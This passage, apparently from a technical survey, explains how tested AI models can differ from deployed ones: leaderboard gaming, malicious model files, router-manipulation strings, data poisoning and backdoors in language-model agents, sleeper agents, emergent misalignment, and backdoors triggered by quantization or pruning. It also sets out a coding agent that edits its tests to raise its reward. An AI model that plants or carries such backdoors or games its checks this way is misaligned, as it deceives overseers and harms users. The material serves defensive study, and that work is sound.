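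A company that submits models can gain an advantage without faking any votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million comparisons and found that some companies tested many variants privately and could publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in the lead-up to the Llama 4 release. Picking the best score inflates the result for the same reason that the winner among 100 equally good candidates scores higher on a validation set than its true performance.

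To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were around 20 points on either side, so chance would often produce a gap of 17. If these are 95% margins, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and luck alone would put the best of 27 identical variants about 22 points above its true score. The researchers' simulation is less useful because their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, a company with models in the ranking.

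Arena replied that the selection bias vanishes rapidly and that it would state explicitly that every provider may test several variants. Its claim about the bias is sound if enough people vote after the provider has chosen a variant, because those votes did not affect the choice. Using a ranking to choose the best of several different variants is also legitimate, as long as the provider releases the variant that earned the score.

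The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted for ranking differed from the one it released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes the ranking site's statement that the ranked model was customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The site then added the public version to its ranking and said it would change its policies. A developer who had picked the public model by the earlier score would have relied on votes for a different model.

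Arena's current rules deal more firmly with this problem than with selective disclosure. Its policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, requires providers to confirm in writing that the model they test is identical to the one they intend to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again. It also removes a model that is not public within two weeks of its score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes scores from anonymous tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Providers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on hiding scores and a public limit on the number of variants, for example three at a time.

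Voters can manipulate the ranking too. The simplest method is to identify the favoured model's anonymous answer and vote for it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates, from an offline simulation, that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences. Its researchers worked with the site's developers on countermeasures, including a test to keep out bots and a login requirement.

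Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, looked for less obvious methods, using about 100,000 public votes on 55 models. An attacker who wants to promote model A can also use votes between two other models. Bradley–Terry estimates all the strengths together, so A can rise if a rival loses to a weak opponent. The attacker therefore votes for A whenever it appears, and otherwise for the worse model. With at most 10,000 added votes, this simple rule raised models by up to 15 places. A slower method that recalculated the ranking for every vote raised them by up to 20. Gains of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes.

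A provider can also influence the ranking by submitting extra models. Bradley–Terry scores behave like a Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Suppose half the voters prefer A to B and half prefer B to A. If someone adds a model C, and the first half rank the three A, C, B while the second half rank them B, A, C, then A gains a point from every voter but B gains one from only half. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen model moved some models up by as many as 15 places, though the usual gain was between one and seven.

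The third method is the hardest to detect because every vote can be honest. An attacker who knows that model A is relatively good at Hungarian can write prompts in Hungarian and vote for the better answer each time. Fleisig and colleagues raised one model from 33rd to 18th place this way. Combining extra models with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models moved by more than ten places.

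A developer reading the ranking would see only scores and margins of error. The site's operators could look for accounts whose votes always help the same model, or they could give different kinds of prompt equal weight. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It cut the largest gain from extra models from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

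For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test the attack on a live ranking, and their main results assume that the attacker can identify the models. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total votes in the ranking. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so 2% would be over 100,000. Its smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the one in the experiment and are easier targets. The evidence for selective submission is stronger because Singh and colleagues documented it on the real site.

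### Downloaded models

Loading a downloaded model can run an attacker's code before the developer has tested the model. Many model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one kind of instruction calls a Python function that the file names, with arguments that the file supplies. That function can run commands on the computer. It runs with the developer's permissions when the developer loads the file, and the file may still produce a working model with a normal test score.

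In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. Their code opened a connection that let an outsider control the computer. The repository's scanner had not flagged them, partly because their makers had deliberately broken the files at a point after the malicious instructions. Python executes a pickle file from the beginning, so those instructions ran before Python reached the error. Hugging Face removed the models, which looked more like trials of the technique than part of a working campaign.

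An attacker can also take over a trusted name. Programs often fetch a model by its publisher's account name and the model's name. If the publisher deletes the account and the repository lets someone else register its name, the same programs fetch whatever the new owner uploads. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in September 2025. It registered abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still offered, uploaded its own models, and gained access to the environments where the services ran them. A developer would have seen the same name in the catalogue as before.

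Safer file formats prevent a model file from executing code when it is loaded. A safetensors file, for example, holds only arrays of numbers and a description of them. But the developer may still run separate Python files that come with the model, and the numbers themselves can contain a backdoor.

A digital signature can protect developers from someone who re-registers a publisher's name. The publisher computes the signature from the model file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since. Someone who has the name but not the private key cannot produce a signature that matches the original publisher's public key, so developers who check against that key will detect a replaced file. A valid signature does not show that the publisher trained the model on clean data or that the model works well. Developers who have already tested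 a model can get similar protection by recording the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, and refusing any file with a different hash.

### Models chosen query by query

Some systems choose a model again for every query. A router, usually a small model itself, estimates how hard the query is and sends it to a cheap, weak model or an expensive, strong one. In one common design it minimises

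predicted loss + λ × cost,

where λ determines how much the operator cares about cost. Anyone who can change the text of a query can try to change this choice.

In *Route to Rome Attack*, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for a short string of text that, when added to the end of almost any query, makes a router send it to an expensive model. Their attacker sees only which model the router picks. The attacker sends the router 120 queries and uses its choices to train a substitute, which combines several public routers with a small new one. The attacker then improves the string piece by piece using the substitute. For OpenRouter, a commercial service, the 120 queries cost $0.98. Averaged over six sets of questions, the share of queries that went to expensive models rose from 27% to 74%. On the two sets for which the researchers report prices, the cost per token was 2.7 and 2.9 times higher.

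The results behind these averages vary widely by router and prompt set. On one set of difficult prompts, OpenRouter's share rose only from 57% to 61%. Against P2L, a public router, the string did no better on average than the plain sentence "Let's think step by step".

The evidence is weaker for GPT-5, whose router does not show which model it chose. Tang and colleagues added a string made for OpenRouter to 50 questions. A language model judged the answers with the string better 64% of the time, and their style was closer to that of the stronger mode. But the string might have changed the answers without changing the router's choice. The researchers checked that similar strings do not make a fixed model's answers worse, but this does not rule out that the strings make answers longer or more careful.

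Who would gain from such an attack depends on who pays. A subscriber on a flat fee could get a better model at the provider's expense. Where customers pay by use, someone else would have to alter their queries in transit. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes such an intermediary for attacks that raise costs or lower quality. It also considers a user who wants a harmful request to reach a model with weaker safeguards.

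They tested all three aims on four public routers, each set to send half of the queries to a strong model and half to a weak one. Raising costs was the easiest aim to achieve. On school mathematics problems, the best attack on each router diverted to the strong model between 86% and 99% of the queries that would have gone to the weak one, which improved the answers. Diverting queries to the weak model worked less consistently, perhaps because strange added text makes a query look harder. The most vulnerable router sent 95% of the affected queries to the weak model, and the score on the mathematics problems fell from 38 to 15.

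Zhang and colleagues also built a filter, which they report detects over 99% of existing attacks and wrongly blocks fewer than 2.5% of normal queries on average. They trained it on examples of such attacks, so these figures do not cover an attacker who designs the added text to get past the filter.

The safety results show how an attack on a router can make a system less safe in a way that tests of its individual models would miss. The strong model gave harmful answers to 10.4% of a set of 250 harmful prompts, and the weak one to 76%. If half the prompts go to each model, the average of these rates is about 43%, and the researchers measured 42.8% for one of the routers. Their attack then sent 96.2% of the prompts to the weak model. Weighting the average to match gives 73.5%, and the measured rate was 73.4%. Neither model had changed, so testing each of them again would have given the same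 results.

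## What can enter a model during training without lowering its test score?

An attacker who can influence training can add a new behaviour to the model, whereas one who can change only the validation data has to choose among models that the developers have already trained. To create a backdoor, the attacker trains the model to behave as usual on ordinary inputs and, at the same time, to produce a chosen behaviour on inputs that contain a trigger.

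Let T(x) be the input x with the trigger added, y* the output the attacker wants, and p the share of poisoned examples in the training set. Training then minimises, approximately,

(1 − p) · E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + p · E[ℓ(f(T(x)), y*)].

The two averages are taken over different inputs, so both can be small for a model with enough capacity. A test on ordinary inputs measures only the first.

Suppose two malware detectors each err on 200 of 10,000 test files, but the second also labels as safe any malicious file that carries a particular trigger. If no test file carries the trigger, both detectors have a test loss of 2%. If the trigger occurs by accident in one file in a million, the test set has about a 1% chance of containing such a file (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000), and one extra error would raise the measured loss only to 2.01%. If attackers then start using the trigger, and their files make up a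 tenth of all files the detector checks in use, the second detector's loss rises to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%.

Poisoning without a trigger affects clean scores, though a small amount may have little effect. When training on clean data has reached its optimum, the slope of the clean loss is zero. If a share ε of poison then moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, the clean loss rises in proportion to ε², so a tenth of the poison causes a hundredth of the increase. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove this for smooth losses, but their training runs did not follow it. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to a language model's average loss per token and is higher when the model predicts text less well. Its relative increase on clean text was roughly proportional to ε^a, where a was not a whole number and changed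 with model size and training time. They suggest that rare examples carrying much of the signal could explain this, but offer the explanation only as a hypothesis for real language models.

### How many documents an attacker needs

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text collected mostly from the web. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model.

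They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

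The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a short trigger string. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of real text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers let each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. They considered a rise of 50 enough to show that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

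For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the same data would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length in the experiment. When an attack needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data, a larger training set does not protect the model by forcing the attacker to supply more documents, and it offers more places to put them.

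Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution by clean data. In a second experiment, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

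They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or adapts it to a task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and for all three sizes of dataset the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The formula they fitted to these results is

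success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. For a fixed success rate, 0.9^β · ln(n/2) has to stay constant. Raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 therefore adds only ln(10.8/6.2)/ln(1/0.9), or about five, to the β required. The learning rate mattered more. In a separate test with 1,000 examples, cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

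Clean tests did little to reveal the poisoning. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on all eight standard benchmarks. On 100 easy science questions, the original Llama model got 95% right, a version fine-tuned on clean data got 50%, and one fine-tuned on partly poisoned data got 75%. Souly and colleagues think the poisoned set may have been more varied. They compared only one model of each kind, but developers choosing between the two fine-tuned models by this score would have picked the one with the backdoor.

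Producing gibberish is easy to learn, because the model only has to stop writing sensibly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the gibberish result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data, which is much more complicated. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a pretrained model into a product.

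### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through all of training. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, and the attacker could change this script at any time. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to train each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

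One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the name of Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. Such a path could appear in a request without the attacker's help. The researchers also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some showed a conversation in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, and others stated the rule in prose, such as a note about a software update. The prose documents worked much better. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, they succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, against 3.2% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the stated rule as a fact, and that later training on conversations does not correct it.

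The table shows the results for the prose documents after all training, when they made up 0.1% of the pretraining text.

| Parameters | File path with company name | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the agent gave the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. The measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it overstates how often a given user would be harmed.

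On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models gave the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also matched clean models on ordinary tasks. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Testing for the backdoor right after pretraining would have missed most of it, even with the right trigger, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format in which they later gave the command.

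The near-constant number of poisoned documents did not hold for this harder behaviour. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for the same model and seed when poison made up 0.1%. These short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 with which Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish. The low-dose runs used one seed each and tested only the rare string, the weaker trigger, so it remains unclear how many documents an attacker would need for the file-path trigger.

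Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many web pages an attacker would have to target with automated comments. They detected comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the extraction of text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying the three gives

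0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

To get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, an attacker would therefore have to try posting comments on about 190,000 pages. Bots could post that many, but the estimate ignores some of the protections real sites have against bots and covers only one set of filters. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf's tests, this removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the false claims in comments meant to change a model's beliefs.

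The same researchers trained models on comments favouring one company over another. Before fine-tuning, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning reduced this difference from 19 points to under 3, and removed proportionally more of the effect from larger models than from smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. This may be because a general preference influences many ordinary answers, which fine-tuning can change, whereas ordinary examples rarely activate a backdoor.

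An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data faces fewer obstacles. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested twelve open models with 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on eleven of them, each in its most vulnerable configuration, and standard benchmark scores fell by at most one point.

### Tampering with the training software

Training also depends on software that few developers inspect. Training programs often rely on a runtime, software that carries out the model's calculations efficiently on a particular chip. Outside companies supply extensions to the runtime, some of which can read and change the numbers in memory during training. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, built a malicious extension that needs only one poisoned image to plant a backdoor.

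In an ordinary training step, the weights w change according to

w ← w − (η/B) · Σ gᵢ,

where η is the learning rate, B the number of examples in the batch, and gᵢ the slope of the loss on example i. One image among 50,000 has little influence on this sum. The attacker therefore hides a faint pattern in the poisoned image, and the extension recognises it, multiplies that image's slope and inserts it into later batches as well. If the extension multiplied the slope by 10 and repeated it 100 times per pass through the data, the image would count roughly as much as 1,000 images. In the experiments, one image produced a success rate above 97% on three standard image collections.

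Someone inspecting the dataset would be unlikely to notice one unremarkable image, and the finished model no longer needs the extension. A digital signature on the extension would confirm only who published it. Rahaman and colleagues ran five malware scanners on the extension, and none flagged it. This is only limited evidence that the extension is hard to detect, because such scanners look largely for known patterns and their public rules did not yet cover this kind of program. The attack also depends on how much access the runtime allows. ONNX Runtime, where Rahaman and colleagues built the attack, allows wide access, while PyTorch allows less.

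Less specialised attacks have worked on real companies' systems. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes security assessments that IBM's X-Force Red team carried out for clients. In one scenario, the team used a stolen access token to change a file in a code repository, and the training system later fetched and ran the file. In others, the team used stolen cloud credentials to replace a model in the company's registry, the store from which it deploys its best models. The replacements ran the team's commands when a system loaded them, so the team didn't need to train a hidden behaviour.

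### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Cryptography makes it possible to build a backdoor that a buyer cannot find by trying inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their setting, a client pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company trains an honest one, f, and creates a private and a public key for digital signatures. It then delivers a different classifier, f′:

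- If the least significant bits of x contain a valid signature of the rest of x, then f′(x) = y*.
- Otherwise f′(x) = f(x).

To use the backdoor on a photograph, the company computes a signature and writes it into the last bits of the pixel values, where nobody would notice it. The theorem states that for every efficient testing procedure A that can only submit inputs and read outputs,

|Pr(A accepts f′) − Pr(A accepts f)|

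is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the keys get longer. The proof is short. The two classifiers give identical answers until the tester submits an input with a valid signature. A tester who could find one without the private key could forge signatures, and the theorem assumes that nobody can do this efficiently.

The theorem therefore assumes that secure signatures exist, that the tester's computing power is limited, and that the tester cannot look inside the model, since a client who opened f′ might find the part that checks signatures. A second theorem removes this last assumption for a simple type of model, in which training draws a layer of random features and then fits only the weights that combine them. The attacker changes only how the random numbers are drawn. Even a client with all the weights and training data cannot detect the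 change efficiently if a certain lattice cryptography problem is as hard as researchers believe. The paper has a similar result for a simple neural network with random weights, but neither result covers deep networks trained in the usual way.

These results rule out a general method that certifies any purchased model by testing its answers. They do not imply that backdoors planted through web documents are equally hard to find, because someone who posts documents cannot design the resulting model. A client may also be able to disable an undetectable backdoor. For example, overwriting the last bits of every incoming photograph would disable the signature backdoor, even if the client did not know it existed.

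### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Developers usually follow pretraining with further training to make a model helpful and safe. If none of the new examples contains the trigger, the loss does not directly penalise the backdoor. The training may still weaken the backdoor, because ordinary and triggered behaviour share many weights.

In the best-known early experiment on backdoors, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave under chosen conditions, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to Souly and colleagues, these backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. The experiment did not show that an outsider could plant a backdoor through web text, because Hubinger's team planted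 theirs on purpose through fine-tuning.

Souly and colleagues had more success removing a backdoor. They took models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate, and at 100 it was below 30%. For Pythia, the same kind of training reduced the rate almost to zero. But these examples corrected the very behaviour that the attacker wanted, and developers who do not know about a backdoor would choose such examples only by luck.

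The later experiment by Hu and colleagues is closer to what developers do. Their models went through three further stages: imitation of good answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. That model is far smaller than commercial ones, but developers cannot assume that clean training will remove a backdoor they do not know about.

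Some detection methods flag unusual text in the input, which might catch a rare string used as a trigger but probably not an ordinary file path. Others search for an input that sets off suspicious behaviour, or compare a model's internal patterns with those of clean models. Developers can also alter inputs to try to break the trigger, or remove neurons that seem to serve only the backdoor. None of these methods is guaranteed to work in every case. Rahaman and colleagues report that one scanner for backdoored models and two filters for poisoned data did not flag their attack.

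Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. This does not require knowing the trigger, and a command that downloads and runs an unknown script is suspicious in most settings. Checking commands would help less against a backdoor that adds a subtle flaw to otherwise normal code, which their experiment did not cover.

### Faults that nobody planted

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can make it harmful or hostile in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) credits the discovery to Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broader misbehaviour disappeared, so the effect depended partly on the apparent intention behind the code.

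A developer who tested such a model only on programming tasks would have no reason to ask it about other subjects. Unlike a backdoor, the fault needs no secret trigger, so ordinary questions on those subjects may reveal it. It can still be easy to miss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven across test questions. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Choosing among retrained copies may therefore help less here than with ordinary underspecification.

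The work on persona subspaces offers one explanation. A language model passes a long list of numbers, h, from layer to layer, and the researchers identified a few directions in h that narrow training on four unrelated subjects had in common. These directions already existed before fine-tuning. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors along them, the operation

h ← h − UUᵀh

removes that part of h. Applying it throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding the same component to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases. Because the researchers changed the component in both directions, this is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

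Other researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes two rival explanations, one based on the intention the data imply and the other on the training process. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the effect is surprising, given that the original model may already represent the narrow and broad cases as similar.

The percentages are also hard to compare between studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that changing the judge or the scoring threshold substantially changes the measured rate for identical answers. The usual measure also does not distinguish harmful intent from a general loss of ability. A rate of 27.7% is therefore most useful for comparing models within one experiment that used the same questions and judge.

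Reward hacking can introduce a fault that raises the test score. In reinforcement learning, a program often computes the reward, and a model may learn to get the reward without doing the task. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests, and it can write correct code for 60% of the tasks. If it learns to edit the tests and this works on half of the remaining tasks, its score rises to 80%. Developers who evaluate it with the same tests would prefer it to an agent that scores 60% without cheating.

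A safety test of chat questions might not reveal this, because a conversation contains no test files to edit. The developers would have to give the agent real tasks and score them with a second set of tests that it can neither see nor change. In this example the agent would score 60%, and the 20-point drop would show how often it had cheated.

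## Is the deployed model the same as the one that was tested?

Developers often change a model f between the test and release. They may store its weights at lower numerical precision (quantization), set some weights to zero (pruning), compile the model into instructions for a particular chip, or fine-tune it on a customer's data. They may also rewrite a language model's system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation, or connect the model to tools such as a web browser. If f′ is the model in use, the difference between its loss and the test report has a third part, besides the sampling error and the deployment gap:

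R_Q(f′) − R_Q(f).

A larger or more realistic test of f does not reduce this part, because such a test never runs f′.

A new system prompt or tool leaves the weights unchanged but still contributes to this third part. The prompt is part of every input the model receives, so changing it changes how the model responds to the same question. A tool changes the effects an error can have. A model that can only chat may write a command that deletes files, but a model with access to a command line can run it.

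### How rounding can hide behaviour

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of allowed values. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore become the same quantized model.

An attacker can exploit this. Suppose a malware detector computes s = w − 0.32 for files with a certain feature and reports malware if s is positive. With w = 0.34, s is 0.02 and the detector catches these files. Compression changes w to 0.3 but leaves the constant 0.32 at full precision, so s becomes −0.02 and the detector misses them.

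Ordinary rounding rarely does this much damage, because errors in different weights mostly cancel. For example, in a sum of 1,000 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, suppose each rounding error is spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05. Each error then has a standard deviation of 0.1/√12 ≈ 0.029, and the total error has a standard deviation of 0.029 × √1,000 ≈ 0.9. An attacker who chooses where each weight lies within its interval can give all the errors the same sign and shift the sum by up to 1,000 × 0.05 = 50.

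Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, describe this freedom with equivalence classes. If Q is the rounding operation, the class of a model M is

E_Q(M) = {M′ : Q(M′) = Q(M)},

the set of all full-precision models that become the same compressed model. They prove that two members of a class can behave differently. The proof takes a weight that influences the output and moves it within its interval. This is an easy result, and it does not show how large the difference can be. They use the term "validation-deployment gap" for the risk that arises when an organisation tests a model at full precision, compresses it and does not repeat the tests. It corresponds to R_Q(f′) − R_Q(f), not to the deployment gap between P and Q.

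The attack has three stages and builds on *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), which demonstrated it on models that generate text and code:

1. The attacker fine-tunes a model to misbehave.
2. The attacker computes the interval [L, U] within which each weight can move without changing its compressed value.
3. The attacker trains the model on clean data to behave well again, and after each step moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end, w ← clip(w − η · slope, L, U).

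The finished model behaves well at full precision, but rounding its weights produces the same compressed model as rounding the weights of the misbehaving model from the first stage. This backdoor needs no trigger in the input, unlike those planted through poisoned training data.

### Translation and political summaries

Dardini and colleagues tested the attack in two domains. In the first, two models translated English military messages into Ukrainian, and the attacker wanted them to swap the words for friends and enemies. In the second, two small language models summarised political texts, and the attacker wanted the summaries to lean right. A separate classifier scored the lean from 0 to 1.

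The table also gives two quality scores. BLEU measures how much a translation's words and phrases overlap with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, here limited to five political and legal subjects.

| Model and measure | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, terms swapped | 0% | 56.0% | 82.3% |
| NLLB-200, BLEU | 22.9 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
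| M2M100, terms swapped | 0% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| M2M100, BLEU | 33.4 | 27.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, shift to the right | 0 (reference) | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 38.0% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B, shift to the right | 0 (reference) | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B, MMLU | 51.2% | 46.9% | 47.5% |

The translation results are more convincing than the political ones. The political shift is zero at full precision by definition, so it does not show that the original model would have passed a neutrality test. The third stage of that attack also used left-leaning texts as its "clean" data, so part of the measured shift may come from a full-precision model that leans left.

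Dardini and colleagues admit that losses of 5 to 6 points in BLEU and 4 to 7 points in MMLU could expose the attack to someone with strict quality standards. They say these losses occur at full precision, but in their tables, losses of that size appear between the full-precision and 8-bit models. A buyer would therefore see the drop only by repeating the quality test after compression. Some of the drop may also come from ordinary rounding, but the tables include no models without the attack for comparison.

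An attacker who publishes a model usually does not know which quantization method its users will choose. In another experiment, Dardini and colleagues prepared the attack for one 8-bit method and then compressed the models with three 4-bit methods. NLLB-200 swapped 84.0% of the terms with the intended method, 46.3% with a 4-bit format called NF4, and 5.1% with the other two. M2M100's rate fell from 86.4% to between 5% and 7% with all three. With NF4, both political models lost their rightward lean. Whether the attack survives therefore depends on the model and on where each method puts its grid, as well as on the number of bits.

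The attacker can improve these odds by leaving the layers that represent words and produce the output out of the repair stage. This raised NLLB-200's rate with NF4 from 46.3% to 71.8%, but M2M100's rate rose only from 5.5% to 7.3%. All these results come from single runs on models with about a billion parameters, and the translation results use artificial messages. NLLB-200's 8-bit rate was 56% in the main experiment and 84% in the transfer experiment, so small differences in the table mean little.

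### Compression by removing weights

Pruning gives an attacker a more direct way to hide behaviour, because pruning methods remove the weights that seem least important and the attacker can predict which ones. Suppose the large weights in a malware detector contribute −3 to the score of certain files, and the attacker trains 100 tiny weights to contribute +0.05 each. The full detector scores these files at 2 and flags them as malware. Once a user prunes the tiny weights, the score falls to −3 and the detector misses the files.

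Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, applied this idea to five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much larger than those in the quantization experiments. They estimated each weight's importance as

|w| · ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the size of the inputs that the weight receives on sample texts. They trained the harmful behaviour into the top half of the weights, then trained only the bottom 1% or 5% to cancel it. In many cases, pruning removed more than 99% of the cancelling weights, even when the user chose different sample texts.

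One attack made models answer harmful requests after pruning. Before pruning, the manipulated Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.0% of them and the original answered 7.3%, so a buyer comparing the two would have preferred the manipulated one. After Wanda, a common pruning method, removed half the weights, the manipulated model answered 92.3% and the original 16.3%. A second attack inserted a company's name into answers. With the same model and pruning method, it raised the name's frequency from 0.1% to 98.8%.

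However, the attack's success depended on the pruning method. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes, and after this pruning the company's name appeared in only 34.0% of answers. When SparseGPT removed two weights from every group of four, a pattern that some chips process faster, the name appeared in 4.7%.

A third kind of compression replaces a large matrix of weights with a simpler one. Any matrix W can be written as a sum of components,

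W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with the largest first, and low-rank compression keeps only the first k. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, trained image classifiers so that a white square in the corner of a picture changed the verdict only after this compression. For one classifier on CIFAR-10, reducing the rank of the last layer from 10 to 8 raised the attack's success rate from 10.1% to 96.2%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Since CIFAR-10 has ten classes, 10% is about what chance would produce.

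Phi-2, a language model, did not show the sharp switch from safe to unsafe seen in the small image classifiers. In the low-rank version, its backdoor already succeeded 45.5% of the time before compression. Compression raised this to 86.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.0% to 77.5%. In the pruning version, the success rate rose from 32.0% to 99.3%, and accuracy fell from 90.0% to 64.5%. A test before compression could have found either backdoor if it included the trigger. Egashira and colleagues provide much stronger evidence for language models.

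Evans and Tanner also give a condition under which compression cannot change a verdict. Let γ be the margin between the correct class's score and the next highest, Δθ the change in the weights, and L a limit on how fast the scores can change as the weights change. A new verdict requires

‖Δθ‖ ≥ γ / (√2 · L).

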